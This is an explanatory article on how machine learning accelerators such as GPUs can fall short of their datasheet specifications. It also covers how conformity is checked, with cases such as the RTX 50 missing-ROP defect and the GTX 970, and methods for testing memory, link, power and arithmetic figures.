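# When machine learning accelerators fall short of their specifications, and how conformity is checked

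## What an accelerator's specification states and what counts as falling short

A machine learning accelerator is a processor used mainly to train or run machine learning models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones are also accelerators. Each has a specification that gives its operations per second, the size and speed of its memory, the speed of its links to other chips, its power draw and the number formats it supports. These are its declared characteristics, which are properties the maker or seller states along with the conditions under which they hold. A device is nonconforming if it fails to meet any of them under those conditions.

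Buyers plan data centres around these figures, and governments have begun to regulate by them. A US export rule of January 2026 requires independent laboratories to confirm chip specifications. But a specification often guarantees less than a newcomer would think.

### The parts of an accelerator

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Running the model mostly means multiplying blocks of weights by blocks of input data and adding up the products. These blocks are called matrices. The multiplications are largely independent of one another, so a chip can do many at once. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* accordingly introduces the GPU as a highly parallel processor.

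AMD's datasheet for the Instinct MI325X, a GPU from late 2024, lists the usual components. The chip has 304 compute units, with 1,216 matrix cores in total. A matrix core is a circuit that multiplies two small matrices in one instruction (NVIDIA calls it a tensor core, and the general term is matrix unit), and the headline speeds for AI work come from these circuits. The same package holds 256 GB of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which can deliver 6 terabytes per second. This rate matters because the matrix units sit idle until the weights arrive from memory. Seven links of 128 GB per second each connect the chip to the seven other GPUs in an eight-GPU server, and one more link connects it to the server's main processor. Models too large for a single device need the links between GPUs. The whole module can draw up to 1,000 watts.

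The ISO/IEC technical report *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of machine learning computing devices* (TR 17903, 2024) defines a machine learning computing device as one "that can be specifically used for accelerating machine learning computing". It gives the example of a neural network processor "and its associated enabling software". If the maker's drivers and libraries are part of the device, then a slow library is a fault of the device, and a tester who swaps in better software is testing a different device.

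TR 17903 describes each characteristic. Datatypes are the number formats the device can process. Operators are the mathematical functions its software library offers to a program. Memory access covers how the device finds and fetches data, and scheduling covers the order and timing of jobs. Topology is the pattern of connections between units, and data exchange is the way data moves across those connections. The report sets no thresholds for these characteristics and has no mandatory requirements, so no device can pass or fail it, and a seller's claim of conformity to it would be meaningless. Most datasheets lead with raw speed in operations per second, but ISO/IEC cautions that this figure does not always reflect performance on a specific task. It considers actual throughput, such as images or sentences per second, better overall evidence.

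### The wording of a datasheet

AMD gives the MI325X a speed of 1,307.4 TFLOPS, or trillions of floating-point operations per second, for 16-bit numbers. The heading over the figure is "peak theoretical performance", and both adjectives deserve to be taken literally. In its footnotes to the MI325X figures, AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* attributes the double-precision peaks to calculations at a "peak boost engine clock" of 2,100 MHz. The 16-bit figure fits the same method:

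1,216 matrix cores × 512 operations per clock cycle × 2.1 billion cycles per second ≈ 1,307 trillion operations per second.

The memory bandwidth is also a product. An interface 8,192 bits wide, at 6 billion transfers per second, moves about 6.1 TB per second. Both figures can be calculated without timing a program. AMD has promised a number of circuits and a clock speed they can reach, but not that any program will run at 1,307 TFLOPS. As a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *A100* explains, makers count a multiplication and an addition as separate operations, so the 312 TFLOPS of NVIDIA's A100 GPU are 156 trillion multiplications and 156 trillion additions per second.

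Of the factors multiplied to get peak throughput, the clock is the least fixed. A chip raises its clock when power and temperature allow and lowers it under heavy load, and "boost" refers to the top of that range. The reference page *peak flops* gives three clocks for the A100: 1,410 MHz at peak, 1,305 MHz when running the Linpack supercomputer benchmark at the power limit, and 1,095 MHz as the base. At the base clock, the A100's peak would be about 242 TFLOPS instead of 312. Whoever submits a Linpack result chooses which clock to use for the theoretical peak. NVIDIA used to calculate from the middle value. The supercomputer maker HPE/Cray used to take the base clock, which understated the theoretical peak and so made the measured speed look like a larger share of it. AMD's programmer documentation, *System Speed-of-Light*, warns that maxima at the highest clock may not be realistic for all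 workloads. *Posts by Ben Sander* describes other measures that AMD now publishes alongside the peak: the highest speed the GPU sustains over a range of matrix sizes, and a typical speed over a set of sizes that the testers fix in advance.

A throughput figure quoted "with sparsity" is twice the figure without it. In the 2:4 sparse mode, two of every four weights are zero, and the chip skips them, but the quoted figure still includes the skipped operations. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet gives the sparse figures, with a footnote that they are half as high without sparsity. The footnote in the later H200 datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024) says only "With sparsity", so readers have to know to halve the figures themselves. Lenovo Press, from the server maker Lenovo, lists both values for the H200 with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), 1,979 TFLOPS without sparsity and 3,958 with it. The lower value applies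 to models that do not contain zeros in the 2:4 pattern. AMD halved NVIDIA's figures before comparing them with its own.

Conventions can even change between rows of the same datasheet. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for its Rubin GPU lists 50 PFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS) for inference, meaning running a finished model, in a 4-bit format called NVFP4, and 35 PFLOPS for training in the same format. The inference figure counts sparse operations, while the training figure counts dense ones, where the chip performs every multiplication counted. The datasheet also lists 33 TFLOPS for 64-bit numbers and 200 TFLOPS for 64-bit matrix multiplication. A footnote explains that the larger figure relies on emulation, in which software uses matrix units to produce a 64-bit result. ISO/IEC TR 17903 describes one such technique, which splits high-precision numbers into parts and recombines the results, and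 notes that such workarounds can reduce accuracy or take more time. A claim that a device supports 64-bit arithmetic therefore means different things depending on how the device does it.

"Up to" makes a figure a maximum. AMD's datasheet for the MI325X lists "Up to 256 GB" of memory in its table, which would be literally true of a device with 200 GB, but the running text gives a plain 256 GB. NVIDIA's Rubin datasheet applies the phrase to every figure with the note "All values are up to and subject to change." For power draw, a maximum is useful. NVIDIA's product page for the H200 lists "Up to 700W (configurable)", a limit that an electrical engineer can plan with.

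That H200 page also has "Now available" at the top and "Preliminary specifications. May be subject to change" further down, so specifications can still be labelled preliminary after a product launches. Announced specifications do sometimes change. According to CRN's *AMD Targets Nvidia With 288-GB Instinct MI325X GPU Coming This Year* (2024), AMD announced the MI325X in June 2024 with up to 288 GB of memory. By that autumn AMD had cut this to 256 GB, and heise online's *AMD explains Instinct accelerator MI355X and cuts memory in MI325X* found its reasons not very plausible.

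Rubin is the larger case. In October 2026, NVIDIA's product page for the 72-GPU Rubin rack carried the label "Available Now" and gave figures that differed from those in the June datasheet.

| Characteristic | June 2026 datasheet | October 2026 page | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, one GPU | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −12.7% |
| Bandwidth of NVLink (NVIDIA's chip-to-chip link), one GPU | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s | −16.7% |
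| Memory bandwidth, rack | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | −11.4% |
| NVLink bandwidth, rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s | −16.9% |
| Network bandwidth, rack | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | +12.5% |
| FP8 training speed, one GPU | 17.5 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS | none |
| Main-processor memory, rack | 54 TB | "Up to 54 TB" | wording only |

NVIDIA cut more from the eight-GPU version's specification. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that total memory bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB/s, or 26%, and memory from 2.3 to 2 TB. The trade press noticed the edit before the end of the month. Amir's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) describes NVIDIA as making it "quietly", and TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) reports that the company then responded officially. The 22 TB/s figure had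 also changed before. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026), it began as 13 TB/s and stood at 22.2 TB/s after a 10% increase in January 2026.

Whether a Rubin GPU with 19.2 TB/s conforms depends as much on the document it is checked against as on the chip. It meets the October page, and it does not violate the June datasheet, because a footnote there left every value open. But if a buyer had copied 22 TB/s into a purchase contract without the footnote, the same GPU would fail the contract's requirement.

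### Five situations behind a disappointing device

An accelerator falls short most clearly when it lacks a part that its specification lists. Some NVIDIA graphics cards from early 2025, for example, had fewer render units than specified, which is a shortfall under any test conditions.

A device may instead reach its specified figure only under narrow conditions. Owners of the DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer from NVIDIA, have argued over its 1 PFLOPS figure. A reply in the forum thread *1PFLOP* confirms that this is a peak for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. The device conforms if the seller states such conditions next to the number, even if few programs meet them. When the conditions are not stated, the dispute is over what a reasonable reader would have assumed, which a measurement cannot settle.

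An accelerator can also meet its specification on delivery and fall short of it later as it wears. The MI325X has a feature called page retirement, which keeps the device running by taking failing regions of memory out of use. Each retired page leaves slightly less memory than the buyer paid for. The datasheet specifies 256 GB but gives no period over which that figure, or any other, should hold.

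Some properties are never declared. ISO/IEC notes in TR 17903 that no normative international standard specifies a common set of operators, so each maker defines its own, and functions with similar names can differ in meaning and in how a program must call them. A buyer whose model depends on a particular operator may find that the new device lacks it or computes it differently. The buyer has a valid complaint, but the device has not failed to conform, because there is no stated requirement to check it against.

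Finally, a device can match its specification exactly and still be the wrong purchase. The June datasheet gives Rubin 17.5 PFLOPS for FP8 but only 250 TOPS (trillions of operations per second) for 8-bit integers, a seventieth as much. The H200, two generations older, reaches 1,979 TOPS on 8-bit integers by the same dense count. A company whose models use 8-bit integers would get about an eighth of the H200's peak speed from Rubin, and could have learned this from the June datasheet. The October page no longer has a row for 8-bit integers, so for anyone relying on that page alone, this speed is an undeclared property.

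### At least or at most

A requirement also sets either a minimum or a maximum. The buyer of an accelerator needs it to run at least as fast as stated, while an export regulator needs it to run no faster, because the aim is to keep faster chips from leaving the country. A chip that runs 10% faster than specified therefore meets the buyer's requirement but may be unlawful to export. For power draw, buyers also need a maximum, since a server room has a fixed supply.

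A test can more easily show that a chip meets a minimum than that it stays below a maximum. Suppose a program reaches 1,000 TFLOPS on some chip. One honest run is enough to satisfy a buyer who asked for at least 1,000 under those conditions. A regulator with a limit of 1,200 learns much less from that run, because a better program might reach 1,300 on the same chip. Low results do not establish a maximum unless the tester can also show that no program could run faster. The theoretical peak is a weak promise to buyers, but it is more useful to the regulator, because no program can exceed it if the number of matrix units, the operations per cycle and the maximum clock speed are correct. The maker also has an incentive to give customers a high figure and the licensing office a low one.

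### Who does the checking, and what a supplier signs

The vocabulary of conformity assessment is older than AI chips and applies to any product. ISO/IEC 17000:2020, *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles*, defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", but does not define "conformity" itself. A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", so an assessor has no basis for checking an undeclared property. The demonstration can also show that a requirement is not fulfilled.

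ISO/IEC 17000 classifies checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by whoever provides the product, a second-party check by someone with an interest in using it, and a third-party check by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. If a chip maker hires an outside laboratory and controls its work, the check is still first-party. ISO/IEC counts regulators who protect consumer and public interests as second parties, along with purchasers.

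Testing determines a characteristic of the product by a set procedure. The assessor then reviews whether the results are adequate, decides whether they show that the product meets the requirement, and can issue a statement called an attestation. In the standard, a first party's attestation is called a declaration and a third party's is called a certification, but there is no term for a second party's. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that an assessor is competent and impartial. An attestation is not by itself a legal guarantee, and it can lapse. Keeping it valid requires surveillance, the systematic repetition of checks, which is the formal way to deal with devices that degrade.

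ISO/IEC 17000 also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about existing results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. Much of the Rubin datasheet is marked "Projected performance subject to change". Such projections can only be validated until someone has run the hardware.

A maker can formally vouch for a product by issuing a supplier's declaration of conformity, which is covered by ISO/IEC 17050-1, *Conformity assessment* (2004). The supplier must identify itself and the product, list the requirements that the product meets, state any limits on the declaration's validity, and date and sign it. The declaration must be based on results from testing, inspection or a similar activity, whoever carried it out, and citing an outside laboratory does not reduce the supplier's responsibility. It must cover every product in a group,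 and for a series of deliveries it must cover every product "as delivered or accepted", so one good sample is not enough, and the wording does not cover wear after delivery. ISO/IEC rejects the popular term "self-certification" because readers could mistake the declaration for the work of a certification body.

An accelerator datasheet is a weak commitment. NVIDIA's Rubin datasheet has no signatory and no test results supporting its specifications, and NVIDIA reserves the right to change every value. A buyer who wants a firmer commitment has to write it into the purchase contract, along with the number format, the clock speed and whether operations on zeros count toward throughput.

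## Installed units, memory, links and power

The quickest way to check an accelerator against its datasheet is to read what the device reports about itself. A small utility queries the driver (the maker's software for operating the device) and prints the model name, the number of processing units, the memory size, the clock speeds and the firmware version. The buyer then compares each value with the datasheet.

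Owners of the DGX Spark and of other brands' versions of the machine, all built around the GB10 chip, posted such printouts in the NVIDIA forum thread *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*. The printouts list 48 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks into which NVIDIA groups its arithmetic units. At 128 units per block this makes 6,144, which matches the figure in NVIDIA's *Hardware Overview*. The printouts show 121.6 or 121.7 GB of memory, while NVIDIA declares 128 GB. The gap is not necessarily a shortfall, because the firmware and operating system reserve some memory, and some programs count a gigabyte as a billion bytes while others count it as 2^30 bytes, which is 7% more. One idle machine shows a current clock of 0.21 GHz against a maximum of 3.00 GHz, so a clock reading means little unless the chip is busy. Two more lines, labelled "spec", give memory bandwidth and arithmetic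 speed. The program prints these figures, which are NVIDIA's declared ones, for comparison, and they would be the same on a broken device.

### Missing render units in the RTX 50 series

In February 2025 a readout of this kind showed that some of NVIDIA's new RTX 50 graphics cards were missing render output units (ROPs), which do the last steps of drawing an image, such as blending colours and writing the finished pixels to memory.

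*NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 Cards Spotted with Missing ROPs* (2025) reports that a Zotac RTX 5090 in TechPowerUp's lab ran slightly slower than other RTX 5090 cards. The site's testers checked clocks, power and cooling but found no cause. A reader who had checked his card of the same model with GPU-Z, TechPowerUp's free utility, then wrote in the site's forum that it had 168 ROPs instead of 176, and that neither new drivers nor the card's second firmware helped. The testers rechecked their sample and also found 168. GPU-Z had displayed the number during the review, but they had not paid attention to it. Reports of affected cards from Gigabyte, MSI, Palit and others followed within about a day. The German site ComputerBase found all 176 ROPs on its own Zotac card of the same model, so testing only that card would have missed the defect.

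GPU-Z reads a card's actual ROP count through NVIDIA's driver, but when no driver was installed it displayed 176, the figure in its built-in database. TechPowerUp had considered this safe because every earlier card model had a fixed count. A defective card would therefore have passed the check on a newly assembled computer with no driver. TechPowerUp soon changed GPU-Z to display "Unknown" for these cards when it finds no driver. Checking was harder on Linux, as the forum thread *Check the ROP unit count under Linux?* records. NVIDIA's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, does not list ROPs. Some owners ran GPU-Z through Wine, a program that runs Windows software on Linux, and got a wrong driver version and the database's ROP count. Later in the thread, a user found the right query in NVIDIA's published driver code and wrote a short program to run it. On a healthy RTX 5090, the program prints 22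 units, a factor of 8, and 176 operations.

Morales's *Nvidia explains the missing ROPs* quotes NVIDIA's statement that less than 0.5% of RTX 5090, 5090D and 5070 Ti chips had "one fewer ROP than specified". The phrase is confusing because the advertised counts are in pixels per clock cycle, and one hardware unit handles eight, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA To Make Good On Rare GeForce RTX 50 GPU Defect* explains. A chip missing one unit therefore has eight fewer ROPs than advertised. NVIDIA put the average loss in graphics performance at 4%, with no effect on AI and other computing work, and said it had corrected the production fault. The statement did not mention the RTX 5080. HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5080 FE Joins List Of GPUs Spotted With Missing ROPs* reported that an owner then posted a readout of an RTX 5080 with 104 ROPs instead of 112. NVIDIA conceded that an early production build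 of that model had the same fault.

Others measured larger losses. TechPowerUp's card was 5.6% slower than NVIDIA's own RTX 5090 in the game Elden Ring and scored 11% lower in the benchmark 3DMark Time Spy Extreme. heise online's *Nvidia's RTX-5000 partly sold with fewer ROPs than specified* reports a loss of about 14% in the same benchmark, though the compared cards had different coolers. The video channel Gamers Nexus found a defective RTX 5080 to be up to 11% slower, according to Tom's Hardware's *Defective RTX 5080 takes up to 11% performance hit in gaming*. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5070 Ti manufacturing defect cuts performance by up to 10%* bases its figure on one owner's benchmarks.

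| Card | ROPs specified | ROPs on defective cards | Share missing | Largest loss reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 176 | 168 | 4.5% | about 14%, in one benchmark |
| RTX 5080 | 112 | 104 | 7.1% | 12.7% in one benchmark, 11% in a game |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 96 | 88 | 8.3% | 10% |

Club386's *Nvidia RTX 5080 with missing ROPs degrades to RTX 5070 Ti performance* lists Gamers Nexus results for eight games, with no loss in two, losses of 0.9% to 3.3% in four, and losses of 8.7% and 11% in the other two. The mean loss is roughly 3 to 4%, which is consistent with NVIDIA's average of 4%. But an owner who mostly plays the worst-affected game loses 11%, enough to bring the card down to the level of a model that costs $250 less. heise online suspects that NVIDIA's 4% was simply the share of missing units.

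NVIDIA gave no test results for its claim that the fault does not harm AI work. The claim is plausible because neural networks do not draw pixels, and heise online notes that GPU-Z still showed all 21,760 shader units (the general arithmetic units) on the affected RTX 5090 cards. The inspection is the worrying part for buyers of AI hardware, because NVIDIA and several board makers each passed cards with a fault that a free program shows on its main screen.

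Owners could ask the board maker for a replacement, but every model was sold out, so they faced a wait. Their claim was also not obvious, because NVIDIA had given the ROP count only in a guide for reviewers and not in its public specifications, as heise online points out. NVIDIA settled the matter when it used the words "than specified" to describe the shortfall.

A mismatch can also mean that the reference figure is wrong. An owner of an RTX PRO 5000 workstation card saw 160 ROPs, but published listings gave 176. NVIDIA confirmed that 160 is correct, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA clears up missing ROPs confusion on the RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell*.

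### The GTX 970

In an earlier dispute involving NVIDIA, every card matched its design but the published specification was wrong. The specification sheet for the GTX 970, which went on sale in September 2014, listed 64 ROPs, 2 MB of cache (fast memory on the chip) and 4 GB of main memory. Owners noticed that programs tended to use no more than 3.5 GB. *GeForce GTX 970* (Smith, 2015) reports that NVIDIA then admitted the card had 56 ROPs, 1.75 MB of cache, and memory split into a fast 3.5 GB part and a slow 0.5 GB part. NVIDIA said its marketing engineers had written the reviewers' guide without knowing that the new chip design allowed part of a memory block to be switched off. Smith believed this account, reasoning that NVIDIA had nothing to gain from a lie that was bound to come out.

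GPU-Z did not reveal the error, because its developers did not know about the new design feature either. NVIDIA's DeviceQuery sample program had correctly shown 1.75 MB of cache, and Smith admits that reviewers should have noticed. American buyers sued, and in July 2016 NVIDIA agreed to pay $30 for each card, which usually sold for about $350, and up to $1.3 million in costs, without admitting wrongdoing. The Register's *Bought a GTX 970?* (2016) reported these terms before the court had approved the settlement.

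### Counterfeits and signed identity

A dishonest seller may tamper with the readout, which nobody had done in either NVIDIA case. The model name in a readout comes from identifiers in the card's firmware, which the driver or utility looks up in a table. A counterfeiter who writes a more expensive model's firmware onto a cheaper card can make it appear as that model, sometimes with more memory than it really has. Makers have responded with chips that accept only firmware with the maker's digital signature. This does not help a customer who rents a GPU over the internet, because the customer sees only what the remote computer displays, and whoever controls that computer can alter its software.

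A card's reported specifications are easier to falsify than its results on a hardware test. If a program fills all of the declared memory with distinct values and reads them back, a card with less memory than it reports will return wrong values or fail. Speed tests also expose false specifications, because firmware cannot make a small chip multiply as fast as a large one.

Signed device identity lets a buyer check that a chip came from its stated maker. At the factory, the maker gives each chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The buyer's software later sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns the number and a fingerprint of its firmware, both signed with the secret key, and the software verifies the signature against the maker's certificate. The random number prevents a fake from replaying an old response. NVIDIA supports checks of this kind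 on the H100 and later data-centre GPUs.

A valid answer shows that a chip with a key from the maker took part and that its firmware is the version the maker released. It does not show that the chip is in the machine the buyer paid for, because a fake could forward the random number to a real chip elsewhere and pass on the reply. It also does not cover the condition of the hardware. The RTX 5090 cards with 168 ROPs had genuine NVIDIA chips, so a signature check would have found nothing wrong.

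### Memory bandwidth

For memory speed there is no readout to rely on, and the buyer has to run a test. As for the MI325X, the declared bandwidth is the width of the memory connection times the transfer rate. NVIDIA's *Hardware Overview* gives GB10 a 256-bit connection, which is 32 bytes, and memory that makes 8,533 million transfers per second:

32 bytes × 8.533 billion transfers per second ≈ 273 GB/s.

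Memory could reach this figure only if every wire carried data at every opportunity. Memory chips cannot do this because their cells leak charge and need regular refreshing, the controller has to open a row of cells before it can read from it, and the wires need a pause when traffic changes from reading to writing. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026) estimates usable bandwidth at 85% of the peak for DDR5, the current standard for PC memory, and 80% for the older DDR4.

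The usual test is STREAM, a benchmark with four small loops called copy, scale, add and triad, as *CXL-ClusterSim* (2026) describes it. Triad works on three long lists of numbers. For each position it takes a number from the second list, adds a constant times the number from the third, and stores the result in the first:

a[i] = b[i] + s × c[i].

Each step of the loop reads two numbers from memory, does one multiplication and one addition, and writes one number back, so the speed of the memory limits the speed of the loop. The lists have to be much larger than the chip's caches, or the test measures the caches instead. The tester calculates the bandwidth by dividing the total size of the three lists by the time taken. If each list is 1 GB and the loop takes 14.5 milliseconds, the bandwidth is 3 GB / 0.0145 s ≈ 207 GB/s.

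That is what GB10 owners get. In the forum thread, triad bandwidth was 200 and 205 GB/s on ASUS versions of the machine, 207 on HP's and NVIDIA's own versions, and 213 on a Lenovo version, which is 73 to 78% of the declared 273 GB/s.

Readings from five machines of four brands fell within 7% of one another, so they are more likely to reflect the chip's design or the test program than five defective units. *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry* (Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, obtained with a different method. The team sampled counters in the GPU's cache every 10 milliseconds while the machine ran Mistral 7B, a language model. On transfers of known size, the method was accurate to within 0.28% on an Acer machine and 0.005% on a DGX Spark. The GPU read 13.47 GiB (a GiB is 2^30 bytes) to produce each token, which is a word or piece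 of a word. At 15.5 tokens per second, it read about 224 GB/s. A small amount of writing brought the total to 226 GB/s, or 83% of the declared figure.

So triad does not measure the most that GB10's memory can deliver. A likely reason is that a third of triad's traffic is writes, while a language model producing text almost only reads. Memory settings also affect speed. *Characterizing CPU-GPU Memory Sharing over Unified Memory Architecture* (2026) found that the DGX Spark's GPU was about 8% slower in large reads and up to 27% slower in large writes with ordinary cached memory than with uncached memory. The main processor also shares GB10's memory with the GPU, and *Ripple* (2026) notes that the chip has no direct mechanism for dividing the bandwidth between them. A background job on the main processor can therefore lower the GPU's measured bandwidth even when the machine has no fault.

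Readings can also come out too high. Intel's B580 graphics card has a theoretical bandwidth of 450 GB/s, but *Stencil Computation at the Intersection of AI and HPC* (2026) measured about 840 GB/s with STREAM's triad test. STREAM fills each list with a single repeated value by default, and the card compresses repetitive data on its way from memory. With random numbers in the lists, the reading fell to about 400 GB/s. If a card compresses data this way, a tester who uses the default values could pass it even when half its memory bandwidth is missing.

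As with peak throughput, a reading below the theoretical figure is not by itself a nonconformity, because NVIDIA has not promised that any program will reach it. The datasheet gave "273 GB/s" in May (NVIDIA, 2025) and "Up to 273 GB/s" in October (NVIDIA, 2025). A calculated figure can be correct even if most programs cannot reach it. The GTX 970's memory chips could supply a total of 224 GB/s, but Smith explains that, because of the missing cache block, a program that only read data could get at most 196 GB/s from the fast part or 28 GB/s from the slow part, and never both at once. A buyer who needs a guaranteed minimum should write it into the contract as a triad result with random data, a stated list size and an idle main processor. If that minimum were 200 GB/s, a GB10 machine that reached only 150 GB/s in the same test would fail.

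### Links between chips

Link speeds are ambiguous in a way that memory speeds mostly are not. A link carries data both ways at once, and a seller can quote the speed in one direction or the sum of the two. NVIDIA's 900 GB/s for NVLink on the H200 is the sum of 450 GB/s in each direction, and AMD's 128 GB/s for each link on the MI325X is the sum of 64 GB/s each way.

Even the word "bidirectional" does not settle the question. *Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design* (2026) describes a sixth-generation PCIe link, the standard connection between a main processor and its accelerators, as having a "128 GB s⁻¹ bidirectional peak". The link has 16 lanes at 64 billion transfers per second, with one bit per transfer:

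16 × 64 billion bits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 128 GB/s.

A sixth-generation PCIe link with 16 lanes carries 128 GB/s in each direction, or 256 GB/s in both directions combined. A fifth-generation link of the same width runs at half that rate, so its combined figure is 128 GB/s. Two datasheets can therefore both list 128 GB/s for links that differ in speed by a factor of two.

To test a link, a program copies a large block of data from one device to another many times and divides the bytes moved by the time taken. It then runs copies in both directions at once, and repeats the test for every pair of devices because an average hides one bad connection in a server. The blocks need to be large because with small ones the program mostly measures the delay before each copy starts. Even on a sound link, results fall somewhat below the declared speed because the link also carries addresses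 and error-checking codes.

Training software often needs all GPUs in a server to add up their results and share the total, an operation called all-reduce. Testers can also time this operation, but they have to convert the result before comparing it with a declared one-way link speed. With n GPUs and the usual method, each GPU sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the data, which is 1.75 times for eight GPUs. If eight GPUs finish an all-reduce of 10 GB in 50 milliseconds, dividing size by time gives 200 GB/s, and multiplying by 1.75 gives the speed at which each GPU sent data, 350 GB/s.

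On machines with shared memory, the reported copy speed depends on what the tester counts. Panigrahy and colleagues point out that on GB10, the source and destination of a copy lie in the same memory. Copying 2 GiB therefore causes about 4 GiB of traffic, and a tester who counts only the data copied will report about half the speed of one who counts the traffic.

The computer can also be the cause of a slow link. When it starts, the two ends of a PCIe link negotiate a speed and a number of lanes that both support. An accelerator with 16 lanes in a slot that has only 8 will have half the link bandwidth and still meet its specification. The driver reports the negotiated speed and number of lanes, which the tester should read while data is moving, because many devices slow their links when idle to save power.

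### What a wattage promises

A single machine can have several power figures. For the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's *Hardware Overview* lists a 240-watt power supply. The GB10 chip may use 140 watts of that, and the network card, storage and other parts the remaining 100. The 140 watts are the chip's thermal design power, the amount of heat the maker designs the cooling to handle. A reading of 190 watts at the wall socket covers the whole machine, so it does not show that the chip exceeds its rating.

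Operators can set the power limit on many data-centre cards. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition as "configurable up to 600 W". The card runs cooler and slower at 450 W, so an operator who chooses that setting cannot complain that it misses a speed declared for 600 W.

When power or temperature gets too high, the card automatically lowers its clock, and usually its voltage. Power depends on the clock and roughly on the square of the voltage, so a small loss of speed saves a good deal of power. On GB10 the listed maximum is 3.00 GHz, but the forum thread reports about 2.6 GHz under load, and very large matrix multiplications heated the chip enough to slow it further. The thread's test program therefore reports both a short-burst speed and a sustained one. A ten-second test in a cool room and a one-hour test in a warm cupboard can give different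 results on the same healthy device.

NVIDIA sets conditions for the DGX Spark that affect such tests. The "ideal operating temperature" is 5 to 30 °C, and users must use the supplied 240-watt adapter for "optimal performance". The adapter warning is the first known issue listed in NVIDIA's *DGX Spark User Guide* (2025). Slow performance on a weaker adapter is not a failure to conform. The temperature condition is less clear, because "ideal" does not define what speed the owner may expect at 32 °C.

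### How far to trust the built-in power sensor

Most people who measure a GPU's power read its built-in sensor through nvidia-smi. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, examined how that sensor behaves on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs. They also measured about 20 of these GPUs with an external meter between the power supply and the card.

NVIDIA's documentation gave the accuracy of the power readings as within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found errors of about 5%, or 35 watts at a load of 700 watts. The sensor measures the voltage across a small resistor whose value is accurate only to within some percentage, so the reading is too. On each card the error was very nearly proportional to the load. The readings are therefore reliable for comparing two programs on one card, but not for comparing cards. Their external meter had a rated error of 0.5 amperes, which is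 4% for a card that draws 150 watts at 12 volts, though much less at full load. But they used the same type of meter throughout and still found different errors on cards of the same model, which suggests that the differences came from the cards.

The resistor also affects the power limit. Yang and colleagues mention that some hobbyists bypass it with a piece of metal, so that the card underestimates its consumption and draws more than its rated power. For the same reason, an unmodified card whose sensor reads 5% low could draw about 735 watts under a 700-watt limit, and its own readout would not show the excess.

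Timing causes larger errors than the resistor. On the A100, the sensor averages power over 25 milliseconds and then measures nothing for the next 75. The H100's "instant" reading works the same way. Yang and colleagues ran one short program repeatedly on an A100 and got readings from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which part of the program the sensor measured. On the GH200, which combines a GPU with a main processor, the "instant" reading was supposed to cover the GPU but also included the main processor.

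Their remedy is to repeat the program at least 32 times or for 5 seconds, insert short delays so that the measurement window falls on different parts of it, run four separate trials, and discard the first readings. Across nine workloads, this cut the average error in energy from 39% to 5%. The gaps between windows matter less when checking maximum power, because the tester can hold the load steady, but the readings could still miss brief peaks.

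Later work reflects some of these findings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites NVIDIA's documentation for an error of 5%, instead of the earlier 5 watts. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the GPU's running total of energy consumed, because power readings averaged over a second are too coarse for short tasks. AMD's sensors have been studied less. *PowerSensor3* (2025) found only a few studies of them, and *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) has since compared on-chip and off-chip sensors for the MI250X and MI300. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) still treats built-in readings as the true values and checks them against wall power for only two devices.

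A tester who needs power measurements accurate to better than 5% has to use an external instrument. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) connected a calibrated meter, with an error of 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range, to the four power supplies of a server with four H100s. This meter is far more accurate than the sensor on the card, but it measures the whole server, including the fans, CPUs and losses in the power supplies. To measure one GPU, the tester has to estimate and subtract these, or place the meter on the card's power cables, as Yang and colleagues did.

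## Arithmetic speed: testing a claimed number of operations per second

A chip that reaches its power limit lowers its clock, and the clock is one of three factors behind every claimed number of operations per second:

peak throughput = units × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed.

Qualcomm's *A guide to AI TOPS and NPU performance metrics* gives the same formula for the NPUs in laptops and phones. Peak speed is twice the number of multiply-accumulate units times the frequency, because each unit does one multiplication and one addition per cycle. A chip with 10,000 units at 1 GHz would have a peak of 20 TOPS. According to Qualcomm, makers generally use the highest frequency, and the industry standard is to count 8-bit integer operations.

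### How number format and sparsity multiply the figure

AMD's MI300A combines a GPU and a main processor in one package. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X*, list 228 compute units, 2,048 operations per unit per cycle on 16-bit numbers, and a peak clock of 2.1 GHz:

228 × 2,048 × 2.1 billion ≈ 981 trillion operations per second.

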